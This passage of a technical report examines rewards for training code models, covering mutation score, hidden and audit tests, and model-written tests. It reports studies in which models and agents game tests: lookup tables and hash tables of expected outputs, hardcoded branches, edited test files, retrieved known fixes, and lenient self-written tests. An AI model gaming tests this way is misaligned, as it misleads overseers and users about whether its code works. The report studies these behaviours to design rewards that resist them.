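Here *f_k* is the number of first kills by test *k*, *N* the number of mutants, and *f̄* the average of *f_k*/*N* over the suite. For the three visible tests in the order above, the adjustments are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.03. The test p(5) = 11 loses credit even though it could kill all the same mutants alone. Huang and colleagues accept this bias because they want the strongest tests to come first. Mohsin and colleagues instead divide the credit for each kill among all the assertions that achieve it. If every mutant has the same weight, this gives the last column of the table, where p(5) = 11 gets more than half the credit.

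Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with mutants of about 10,500 Python functions, and rebuilt MIST-RL on the same model and data for comparison. They evaluated the resulting models on UnLeakedTestBench, which contains similar functions, and on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. For CodeContests, they used incorrect programs submitted by human contestants instead of mutants.

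| Training | Mutants killed, UnLeakedTestBench | Correct tests | Wrong submissions rejected, CodeContests | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 27.6% | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| Basic reward only | 18.9% | 42.0% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 72.7% | 32.4% | 64.1% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 68.8% | 44.6% | 61.5% |

Ockhamareto achieved its 49.9 per cent with an average of 2.6 tests per function, compared with 4.7 for MIST-RL. The evaluation counts only the first five tests of a suite, which favours a system that writes about three tests over one that writes a dozen or more. But Ockhamareto's first test alone killed 33.3 per cent of the mutants, more than MIST-RL's first five.

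Rewarding mutation score at the level of the whole suite (second row of the table) added only 4.4 points on UnLeakedTestBench and lost 1.6 on CodeContests. With either the conciseness bonus or segment credit added, the mutation score on UnLeakedTestBench was at least 40 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore depended on giving extra reward for useful tests and short suites.

Part of the gain over the untrained model also comes from writing more tests that work. *TestDecision* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for coverage instead of mutation score, and the trained models still found 58 to 95 per cent more bugs than the untrained ones. The untrained models' tests ran successfully less than a fifth of the time, so there was plenty of room to improve just by writing tests that ran, whichever measure was rewarded. This cannot explain Ockhamareto's lead over MIST-RL, because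 Ockhamareto's share of correct tests was slightly lower.

That share is a weak point of the reward. Suppose a suite has two correct tests, and a third would kill another 10 per cent of the mutants if its expected answer is right. A right answer raises *q* by 0.08, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.067 because a smaller share of the tests is correct. Ignoring the two additions, writing the test raises the expected reward if the answer has more than a 45 per cent chance of being right. The linear coverage reward in CVeDRL required 96 per cent in a comparable case. The results fit this calculation. When Huang and colleagues increased model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the trained models' mutation score rose from 49.9 to 61.0 per cent, but their share of correct tests fell from 68.8 to 60.1 per cent. A developer with a reference solution can run such a suite on it and delete the wrong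 tests, but without a reference, those tests would reject correct programs.

### Artificial faults and human ones

The model trained on mechanical changes, such as a plus turned into a minus, but on CodeContests it had to catch mistakes that people had made while trying to solve a problem. Its lead over MIST-RL there was 12.2 points, down from 18.6, so some of what it learned from artificial faults evidently transfers to human ones. Both systems were trained on mutants, though, so the comparison doesn't show that mutants are a better source of reward than, say, a collection of real bugs.

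Researchers disagree about how closely mutation score tracks real fault detection. Huang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues that found a strong relationship. A later study by Papadakis and colleagues found that most of the correlation vanished once all suites had the same size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question with 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, mutation scores were informative for comparing models, even at equal suite size. The number of tests had almost no correlation with mutation score, so the suite-size explanation from the previous section doesn't seem to apply to tests written by models.

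The study also qualifies the claim that coverage and mutation score are highly correlated. The correlation between average branch coverage and average mutation score was 0.82 across models, but among suites by the same model it was mostly below 0.2. A GRPO group consists of suites by one model for one function, so coverage is probably a poor substitute for mutation score in training. For the same reason, a finding that mutation score separates good models from bad ones only indirectly supports using it to separate suites within a group.

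Zhao, Zhou and Cohen did not compute mutation scores when the models saw the buggy code. Mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the unchanged program, and a test that exposes the bug fails there. This is a further problem with mutating a solution writer's own program. If the program is wrong, the tool must exclude the tests that expose the bug, which are the most useful ones, before it makes any mutants.

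*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* lists three direct measures of how close mutants come to real bugs, one of which checks whether the tests that reveal a real bug also kill the mutants. A reward also needs the reverse, that tests which kill the mutants reveal the bug, and this can fail for special-casing. On the general program, p(3) = 5 and p(5) = 11 each kill all eight killable mutants, so they get the same score. But p(3) = 5 fails on the guarded and table programs, while p(5) = 11 passes on both and even on a program that consists only of `return 11`. Mutants are small departures from a correct solution, which a lookup table is not. A suite with a perfect mutation score can therefore be easy to special-case, particularly if the reward has also kept it short.

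### Overfitting, incidental behaviour and code with little to mutate

Ockhamareto reuses a fixed pool of mutants for each function. Preparing the pool in advance cuts the time to score a test suite from about 110 seconds to about 1 second, but a model might learn to kill those particular mutants and little else. Memorising individual mutants is unlikely here, because training uses 32 functions in each of 240 steps, or 7,680 in total, which is fewer than the number available. The model could still adapt to the kinds of change the tool makes.

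Mohsin and colleagues found some evidence of that in training. After reinforcement learning, their model's tests rejected 91 per cent of mutants made with operators used in training, 84 per cent of those made with operators held out of it, and 79 per cent of variants from a model that had played no part in training. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong repairs that other systems had produced when trying to fix bugs. Those repairs may be harder to reject, so overfitting may not explain the whole decline. The tests rejected 62 per cent of them before reinforcement learning, so much of the improvement carries over.

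Mohsin and colleagues also calculate how little a clean sweep proves. If a suite kills all of *M* mutants drawn independently from one source, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of that source's mutants that would survive is

$$\rho \le 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

The bound is 31 per cent with eight mutants and 3 per cent with a hundred. It does not cover faults from any other source.

Predicting the result takes less compute than using a fixed pool. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a new test and predicts whether it will run, raise coverage and raise the mutation score. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.69 over the three predictions. Using such a model as the reward would bring back the kind of learned judge that DeepSeek-AI had avoided.

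A test writer can also gain kills by testing behaviour that the task never specified. The general program happens to return 1 for *n* = −1, although the task covers only positive *n*. The mutant that replaces `n > 0` with `n != 0` loops forever on the same input. The test p(−1) = 1 therefore passes on the reference solution and, if a timeout counts as a kill, kills a mutant that is equivalent on every valid input. This raises the mutation score from 80 to 90 per cent. The test also rejects a version of the general program that raises an error for *n* below 1, although that version is arguably better.

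Trained models do write over-strict tests, but there is no evidence so far that mutation rewards make them more common. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, the agent's tests accepted 60 per cent of correct alternative repairs before reinforcement learning and 78 per cent after, under a reward that also penalised rejecting a correct patch. A control with an earlier form of mutation reward stayed at 60 per cent. When Mohsin and colleagues also penalised individual assertions that rejected correct alternatives, acceptance reached 84 per cent. Huang and colleagues ran their test suites on only one correct program per task, so they could not detect tests that reject other correct programs.

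A model can raise its mutation score by writing code with little to mutate only if the mutants are made from its own program. The calculations for the table program show this incentive, but none of these papers reports a model that responded to it. Mohsin and colleagues come closest to testing for this, and their reward gives correctness enough weight that a lookup table that fails the hidden tests can't outrank a real repair. Their agent's typical patch shrank from four changed lines to two, but this happened during supervised training, before any mutation reward applied. When several patches pass the hidden tests, the reward for killing mutants still affects which ones the update favours, so it could still push the model towards code whose mutants are easy to kill.

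## Hidden tests in the reward

Hidden tests catch special-casing because a prepared answer is useless on an input the solution writer has never seen. Suppose the hidden tests for the prime task are p(3) = 5, p(4) = 7 and p(10) = 29. The guarded program returns 0 each time, and the table program stops with an error. The version with guards in front of a faulty loop returns 3, 5 and 23. Only the general program passes any of these tests, and it passes all three.

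In the earlier group of two guarded programs, one table program and one general program, using the hidden pass rate as the reward gives the general program an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The table program had tied with the general one on coverage and beaten it on mutation score. The rewrites that raised those scores don't raise the hidden pass rate. The guarded program that uses its last answer as the fallback scored 100 per cent on both measures, but it returns 11 on all three hidden inputs.

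Hidden tests must use inputs that don't appear in the visible tests. If a suite of 20 hidden tests includes the three visible ones, a program that just stores the visible answers in a table earns a reward of 0.15. The suite must also be large enough to catch programs that are occasionally wrong. A program that fails on a tenth of all inputs has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 random tests, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50.

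### When a secret test stops being independent

Training uses hidden tests, but not audit tests, to choose which programs to reinforce, so a good result on the hidden tests becomes weaker evidence that those programs are correct.

Suppose all 16 programs in a group are wrong, each on its own random tenth of the inputs, and a program earns a reward only if it passes all 20 hidden tests. Each program has a 12 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 87 per cent. The update reinforces any program that passes, even though it passed by luck. Twenty fresh audit tests would still catch such a program 88 per cent of the time, because they were not used to select it.

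Over many rounds, the model can adapt to the hidden tests. It probably won't reconstruct individual answers, since an all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit of information per program. It could more easily learn what hidden suites tend to contain, such as small inputs or mostly negative answers. A rising hidden pass rate can therefore mean either that the programs are improving or that the model is getting better at passing this kind of test. To tell which, developers need to keep some tests out of the reward.

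### SpecBench and its two test suites

SpecBench, the benchmark the lookup-table compiler came from, shows how much results on visible and audit tests can differ. Zhao and colleagues assembled 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, a coding agent received a specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature.

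The audit tests combine the features. In the SQL database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while an audit test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference implementation passes both suites. Across all tasks there are 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 audit tests. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

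$$\Delta = s_{\mathrm{visible}} - s_{\mathrm{audit}}$$

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) inside search procedures that required repeated revisions. Visible scores were close to 100 per cent in most settings, but Claude Code's audit scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores. Gaps were generally smaller for more capable models and larger for bigger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

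On the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a hash table, which looks up each output by a fingerprint of the input. The hash table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the audit tests. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the audit tests. The search procedure, AIDE, selected the hash table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

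If the audit tests had served as hidden tests and been the only source of reward, the genuine compiler would have won by 43 per cent to 0. If the visible and hidden pass rates had been weighted equally, the hash table would still have won, by 48.5 per cent to 48. For the compiler to win, the hidden tests would have needed slightly more weight than the visible ones.

The hash table was unusual, because Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that did not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the audit tests. The agent had written a separate handler for each feature, and the code for grouping could not find columns that a join had introduced. Such a program has no code that checks for the test inputs, but a hidden suite that combined features would still give it a low reward. Hidden tests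 can therefore discourage poorly integrated features as well as memorisation.

A small gap is reassuring only if the audit score is also high, because a compiler that does not work at all has a gap of zero. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points.

#### Making the visible suite richer

If the features fail to work together because no visible test combines them, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this with three versions of the visible suite: the original single-feature tests, one with added tests of combinations, and one with combinations about as difficult as those in the audit suite. They kept the audit suite the same throughout.

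The results were mixed. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points when the agent could see tests of combinations. That task has only 11 audit tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, which has 299 audit tests, the gap rose by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a larger set of tests imposing conflicting requirements on tightly connected parts of the program. On several other tasks the gap barely changed. Better tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but the original tests didn't require it, and not when the work is too hard for the agent.

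The agent could read the added tests, so this experiment varied what the tests checked, not whether they were visible. SpecBench also involves no training, since the agents only searched for better programs at run time. As in a GRPO group, programs with high scores survive, but training also makes a successful trick more likely on the next task, and SpecBench doesn't measure that. More search did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study of ten algorithm problems, the same researchers found that 46.8 per cent of optimisation runs improved the score on the public cases but not on the full private set.

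### General code with a special case inside

Hidden tests cleanly separate the table program from the general one because the table program contains no general code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested agents whose solutions were often less clear-cut. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in a directory where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem they held back 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten, as audit tests. Language models also judged the solutions, and a person reviewed every solution that any method flagged.

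The tests matched the task description for 145 of the problems. The published percentages imply that nine solutions to these problems passed the visible tests but failed an audit test. Four of them were legitimate attempts that each failed only one audit test, for reasons such as missing an edge case or running too slowly. The audit tests also missed three of Claude Code's solutions, which passed every test with a heuristic that does not solve the problem in general. The best model judges made no errors on these problems, and the audit tests added little to their verdicts.

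Gabor and colleagues explain that agents often mix general code with hacks, so their programs can pass many of the audit tests. They therefore treated even a single failure as suspicious, which meant also flagging honest mistakes. The evidence is thin, with only 12 confirmed cases, and a hack that both the judges and the tests missed would probably have gone uncounted.

The study's results are more encouraging for hidden tests as a reward. On the 145 problems, no program with hardcoded answers passed all the audit tests. A reward also doesn't have to identify cheating. If a genuine attempt fails on an edge case, it should get a lower reward, but a detector that flagged it as a hack would be wrong.

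The special cases in a mixed program can still raise its reward if the visible tests count too. In the prime example, putting the guards before the faulty loop makes all three visible tests pass, but all three hidden tests still fail. If *V* and *H* each have a weight of 0.5, the guards raise the program's reward from 0 to 0.5. A correct general program gets 1, so the update favours it if the group contains one. Otherwise, the update reinforces the guards. Setting the visible tests' weight to zero removes this incentive, because the guards then add nothing to the reward.

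Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a realistic example of a program that mixes general code with a special case for one test. Opus 4 had to calculate the sizes of expressions in a query-parsing library. It worked out general formulas for most operations but could not derive the value that one test expected. It added a branch that returned 10 for that test's argument and wrote that this was clearly a hack. Most hidden tests would probably run only the general formulas.

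Anthropic also measured special-casing with a classifier and with tests the model could not see. Anthropic calls these tests hidden tests, but they are audit tests in this report's terms because they were used for evaluation.

| Model | Hack rate by classifier | Hack rate by unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% |

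The classifier and the unseen tests catch different things. If both columns cover the same solutions, the classifier flagged at least 21 per cent of Sonnet 3.7's solutions as special-casing even though they passed the unseen tests. The newer models' solutions failed the unseen tests more often than the classifier flagged them, which would make sense if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

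Both measures show improvement, but the table probably overstates it. Anthropic chose these problems because Sonnet 3.7 tended to special-case on them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. In one training environment, though, the classifier's rate also fell, from 54 per cent for Sonnet 3.7 to 15 and 13 per cent for the newer models. Anthropic had changed its monitoring, environments, instructions and reward, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

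### Cheating learned before reinforcement learning

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a failed hidden test as proof of hacking, because ordinary errors and incomplete generalisation cause the same failures. To measure hardcoding on the HumanEval problems, they had a second model check whether each solution copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

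The main experiment concerns what happens before reinforcement learning begins. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, and its reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check of the arithmetic, which does not affect the reward, records whether the model solved the puzzle.

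Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with this reward. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2 per cent that cheated. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

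The trained Qwen model also special-cased more often when writing ordinary functions for HumanEval. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38 per cent hardcoded answers or used a similar shortcut, up from 3 per cent before any of this training. The original cheating examples edited the test or the problem rather than hardcoding answers, so the model seems to have learned something more general than those edits.

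Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest rate of real solutions, about 78 per cent. Developers who select fine-tuning examples by whether they pass the visible tests can teach the model to special-case before the hidden tests enter the reward. Running the hidden tests once on those examples would catch programs like the table program with little extra work.

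Khalifa and colleagues also tried repairing the contaminated model with a penalty. A solution that passed the editable test but failed the separate check earned 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating fell below 20 per cent during training, and larger penalties worked better. On HumanEval, the hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent. Even at *p* = 0.75, cheating earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. The penalty probably worked because a cheating solution scores below its group's average once the group contains enough honest solutions. Cheating here meant editing files, so the experiment did not test a hidden-test reward, but it does suggest that an independent check can suppress established behaviour.

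### Weak and strong suites in training

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared training runs with weaker and stronger test suites in *Themis*. A language model writes one program that generates test inputs and another that rejects invalid ones, and a correct solution supplies the expected answers. To shorten the suites to about 20 tests per problem, Ye and colleagues kept tests that caught wrong solutions written by models of different sizes. They had tried choosing tests by coverage but found it ineffective for competition problems.

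They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from two collections, KodCode and TACO:

| Training problems and tests | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| KodCode, 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| KodCode, 10,000 filtered problems | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| KodCode, filtered problems with Themis tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |
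| TACO, original tests | 18.7 | 57.9 |
| TACO, Themis tests | 20.1 | 59.4 |

On the random KodCode problems, wrong programs often passed and the average reward quickly approached 1. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal, so training stalled. A weak suite can waste a training run even if the model learns no exploit. Filtering out easy problems and problems with few tests helped a little, and replacing the tests helped more.

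The gains from better tests are about one to two points, and Ye and colleagues give no error bars. Their shortened test suites caught up to 94.7 per cent of a set of wrong solutions, against 89.3 per cent for TACO's original tests. Those wrong solutions came from the same procedure that had guided the choice of tests, which may favour Themis. They were also written to imitate programmers at different skill levels, not to game the tests. The experiment supports using stronger suites to train models to program better, but it does not measure how often the models special-cased the tests.

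### Partial credit for a constant answer

A useless program can earn a high reward even on a strong set of tests if the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. Only 168 of the numbers below 1,000 are prime, so a hidden suite of 20 random numbers from that range could easily contain 16 that are not. A program that always answers "no" then earns 0.8 under pass-rate scoring and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring.

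The constant program can be written without knowing any of the hidden inputs. Under pass-rate scoring, it scores higher than a real attempt that gets 14 of the 20 right. Gabor and colleagues describe a similar heuristic, in which a program solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for large ones, where 0 is usually correct.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both all-or-nothing scoring and scoring by the fraction of tests passed. All-or-nothing scoring has two drawbacks. A group in which no program passes every test gives no training signal, and one wrong expected answer among 20 tests removes a correct program's entire reward, where fractional scoring would remove only 0.05. Such errors also increase the incentive to special-case tests. Nine problems in EvilGenie had tests that contradicted the task or accepted only one of several right answers. Codex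 hardcoded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

A compromise is to change the tests. If ten answers are "yes" and ten are "no", the constant program earns only 0.5. Alternatively, if each test requires correct answers to four of the original 20 inputs, drawn at random, the constant program passes only about 38 per cent of the tests.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares pass-rate reward, which gives partial credit, with all-or-nothing reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. With pass-rate reward, the model learned faster at first and ended slightly ahead on pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem. All-or-nothing reward did better when only one of many attempts had to succeed. The two runs solved almost the same training problems, differing on only 97. In this setting, then,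 giving up partial credit did little harm in the end. The comparison can't show whether partial credit encourages constant answers, because these measures count a program that always outputs "no" as a failure.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with all-or-nothing scoring. The Decoder reports that for problems with many tests, the reward used the 15 most challenging. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says this kind of reward prevents the model from printing memorised answers to public tests. That is plausible if the scored tests include unseen inputs, but the claim is based on the reward's design, not on a comparison. Luo and colleagues also kept only problems whose official solutions passed all the tests, which is sensible because one faulty test can cancel the reward.

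### Finding the answer in the environment

Many training tasks and benchmarks for coding agents come from bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects. An agent with access to the internet or to the project's later history can sometimes find the fix instead of working it out. Hidden tests don't catch this, because the copied fix is correct and passes them, and it would pass audit tests too. Training then reinforces looking up answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

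In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. When Jain removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

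For Opus 4.8, the retrieved fixes account for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score dropped by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved most of those bugs without looking up the fix. In at least one run, an agent obtained the hidden tests and hardcoded an error message they checked for.

These were benchmark runs, so they don't show what the models did during training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested tried to recover answers even when the environment contained none. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

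### Tests that are narrower than the task

A program can also pass every hidden test because the tests leave out part of the task, such as a kind of behaviour that no test checks or inputs that the input generator never produces. Zhao and colleagues examined a case of the first kind, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all.

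On SpecBench's C compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the audit tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite had checked only valid programs. The compiler contains no guards or stored answers for a reviewer to find. A hidden suite with the same omission would not reward a model for writing the missing checks, and a coverage term could discourage them, as it did for the error check in the prime example.

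The 83.3 per cent is also not a fully independent result, because 150 of the 299 audit tests for this task come from the torture suite, which the developers had already used to build the compiler. If the compiler passed all 150 again, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66 per cent.

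## Tests written by the model being trained

Having someone write good hidden tests for every task is expensive, so several systems train one model to write both programs and tests. The tests then no longer come from someone who knows the right answers, and the model can raise every measure at once. It can test only the inputs its program handles, assert whatever the program returns, or make the same mistake in the program and the tests.

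The model can write tests that assert the table program's own outputs, p(1) = 2, p(2) = 3 and p(5) = 11. These assertions are true, but they avoid every input on which the program fails. The model can also add the wrong entry `3: 4` to the dictionary and the matching test p(3) = 4 to the suite. Even without a table, a model that treats 1 as a prime writes the faulty loop and tests that expect the loop's outputs, p(1) = 1, p(2) = 2 and p(5) = 7.

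| Program | The model's own tests | Passed | Coverage | Mutants killed | p(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | p(1) = 2, p(2) = 3, p(5) = 11 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 6 of 6 | Error |
| Table with `3: 4` added | The same and p(3) = 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 8 of 8 | 4 |
| Faulty loop | p(1) = 1, p(2) = 2, p(5) = 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 8 of 10 | 3 |
| General | p(1) = 2, p(2) = 3, p(5) = 11 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 8 of 10 | 5 |

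The faulty loop and the general program score the same on every measure. The loop fails all three of the task's visible tests, so running them would reveal the fault, but both table programs pass them.

The first two rows could result from collusion, in which training reinforces lenient tests because they help the model's own programs earn rewards. The third row is a shared error, which can occur without any incentive. A better reward can remove the incentive for lenient tests, but correcting a shared error requires information from outside the model, such as the correct value of p(1).

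### Agreement without an incentive

Models often make the same errors in their tests as in their programs, even when they aren't rewarded for making the two agree. *Coding Triangle* (2025) tested models' programs on test cases the models had written themselves. When a model chose the inputs and a correct solution supplied the answers, its programs passed up to 5 per cent more often than on the official tests. When the model supplied the answers too, the difference reached 40 per cent. Part of that increase may come from simpler inputs, since these make the answers easier to work out. On some problems that a model failed entirely, its program still passed all its own tests. The models' tests did catch some errors, though.

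Tests can also agree with code because they copy its behaviour. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) warns that tests generated from existing code can record its bugs as expected behaviour. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), a study of three agents on 240 projects, found signs of this in agents' reasoning, where they based expected outputs on the implementation. The reasoning came from a single model, so other agents may behave differently.

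### CURE's reward for a test

CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests. The researchers ran every program on all 16 tests and on the independent ground-truth tests that come with the task. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, so the model can't raise it by writing lenient tests.

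For the generated tests, a program counts as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests and as wrong otherwise. The reward for a test is

$$R = aW - w$$

where *W* is the number of wrong programs in the group and *w* the number of wrong programs that pass the test. The factor *a* is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 otherwise. The first term is thus a bonus for accepting all the correct programs, and the second is a penalty for each wrong program that gets through. (The published formula multiplies over all programs instead of only the correct ones, which would always make the bonus zero. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

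In the group of two guarded programs, one table program and one general program, only the general program is correct if the ground-truth tests include p(4) = 7, and *W* is then 3.

| Generated test | Correct program passes | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1) = 2 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| p(3) = 5 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| p(3) = 0 | No | 2 | −2 |
| p(3) = 4 | No | 0 | 0 |

A test that every program passes earns no reward, and the test that separates the general program from the others earns the maximum. If the reward were 1 whenever all correct programs pass, p(1) = 2 and p(3) = 5 would earn the same. The easier test would then be the safer choice, because the model is less likely to get its expected output wrong. Wang and colleagues reject the simpler reward for essentially this reason, as they expect it to encourage trivial or overly permissive tests.

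The CURE paper also tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward. Under the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2 per cent of correct tests and 14.7 per cent of incorrect ones. Under CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5 and 9.1 per cent. The simple reward made tests moderately more permissive.

The reward comes from an analysis of how well a set of tests ranks a correct program above a wrong one. With enough tests the ranking becomes reliable if

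$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

where *p_u* is the chance that a generated test is correct, *p*₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *p*₀₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. With the two rates that CURE achieved, the condition holds if only 13 per cent of the tests are correct. That sounds very forgiving, but the analysis treats the tests as independent of one another. If incorrect tests contain the same mistake as the wrong program, that program passes all of them, *p*₀₀ becomes 1, and the required share rises to 61 per cent.

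Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 competition problems. Averaged over both sizes and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points. When each model's 16 tests were used to choose among its 16 programs, the share of problems solved was 9.0 points higher than with the untrained models. This last gain matters most, because a model can also raise its share of correct tests by choosing easier inputs.

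The method needs no ground-truth code, as the paper says, but it does need good ground-truth tests. Suppose the only ground-truth tests are the three visible ones, and add the faulty loop to the group of four. The loop is now the only program that counts as wrong. The test p(1) = 2 catches it and earns 1. The test p(3) = 5 earns 0, because the guarded and table programs count as correct and fail it. The reward now favours tests on the memorised inputs.

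### Code-A1's two models

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different team from CURE's, replace the ground-truth tests with a reference solution. They start from a dilemma that arises when a single model writes both the programs and the tests. If the model can't see the program when it writes tests, the tests are generic and miss bugs specific to that program. If it can see the program, they expect self-collusion, in which the model writes trivial tests because the reward for passing code offsets the penalty for weak testing.

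The strength of this incentive depends on how the rewards enter the update. In ordinary GRPO, each output gets an advantage from its own reward. If tests are rewarded for exposing faults, a lenient test earns a low reward, and the program's high reward reinforces only the program. Collusion becomes much more plausible if the designers add the two rewards together. Text in the program, such as a comment suggesting harmless inputs, could also influence the test writer, but this could happen with a separate model too.

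Code-A1 trains separate models to write solutions and tests, both starting from the same checkpoint. The solution writer gets more reward for passing tests, and the test writer gets more when programs fail. The test writer can read the program, which should be especially useful against special-casing. For example, it can defeat the table program just by picking a number that isn't in the dictionary.

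The test writer's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha \times \text{valid} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{difficulty}$$

with α set to 0.5. The valid share counts distinct tests that run on the reference solution and expect the right answer. The difficulty is one minus the program's pass rate. Once the system has a store of tests that earlier programs failed, difficulty becomes ½(*h* − *n* + 1), where *h* is the pass rate on the stored tests and *n* the pass rate on the new ones. The solution writer's reward also averages the two pass rates, so that it keeps the fixes it has learned.

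If a test has a sensible input but a wrong expected answer, Code-A1 replaces the answer with the reference solution's output before running the program, so the test writer can't make a correct program fail by stating a false answer. Suppose there are no stored tests yet and a program handles easy inputs but fails on hard ones. Five easy tests with correct answers earn the test writer 0.5, and five hard tests with correct answers earn it 1. Five hard tests with wrong answers still earn 0.5, so the test writer gets no less reward for trying hard inputs than for using easy ones, even if it gets every answer wrong.

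Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 9,688 hard problems. The table gives the average share of programs that were correct on three benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Human-annotated tests | 56.2% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| One model in both parts | 55.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Code-A1 | 57.0% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 comes first at every size, but its lead over human-annotated tests is at most one point, and the paper gives no error bars for these averages. Still, the generated tests were at least as useful for training as the existing ones. In one example, a program that searched for triplets with a given sum passed all the human-annotated tests even though it returned duplicates. After training, the test writer produced lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

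An ablation suggests that the benefit comes from letting the test writer see the program. When the 1.5-billion-parameter test writer couldn't read it, the average fell to 55.0 per cent, slightly below the 55.9 per cent for a single model in both roles. Using two models apparently did not help by itself, although the two setups also differed in how they paired programs with tests.

### UTRL's adversarial training

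UTRL also trains two models against each other, but its test writer sees only the task. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight programs from the solution writer and reward a test suite with

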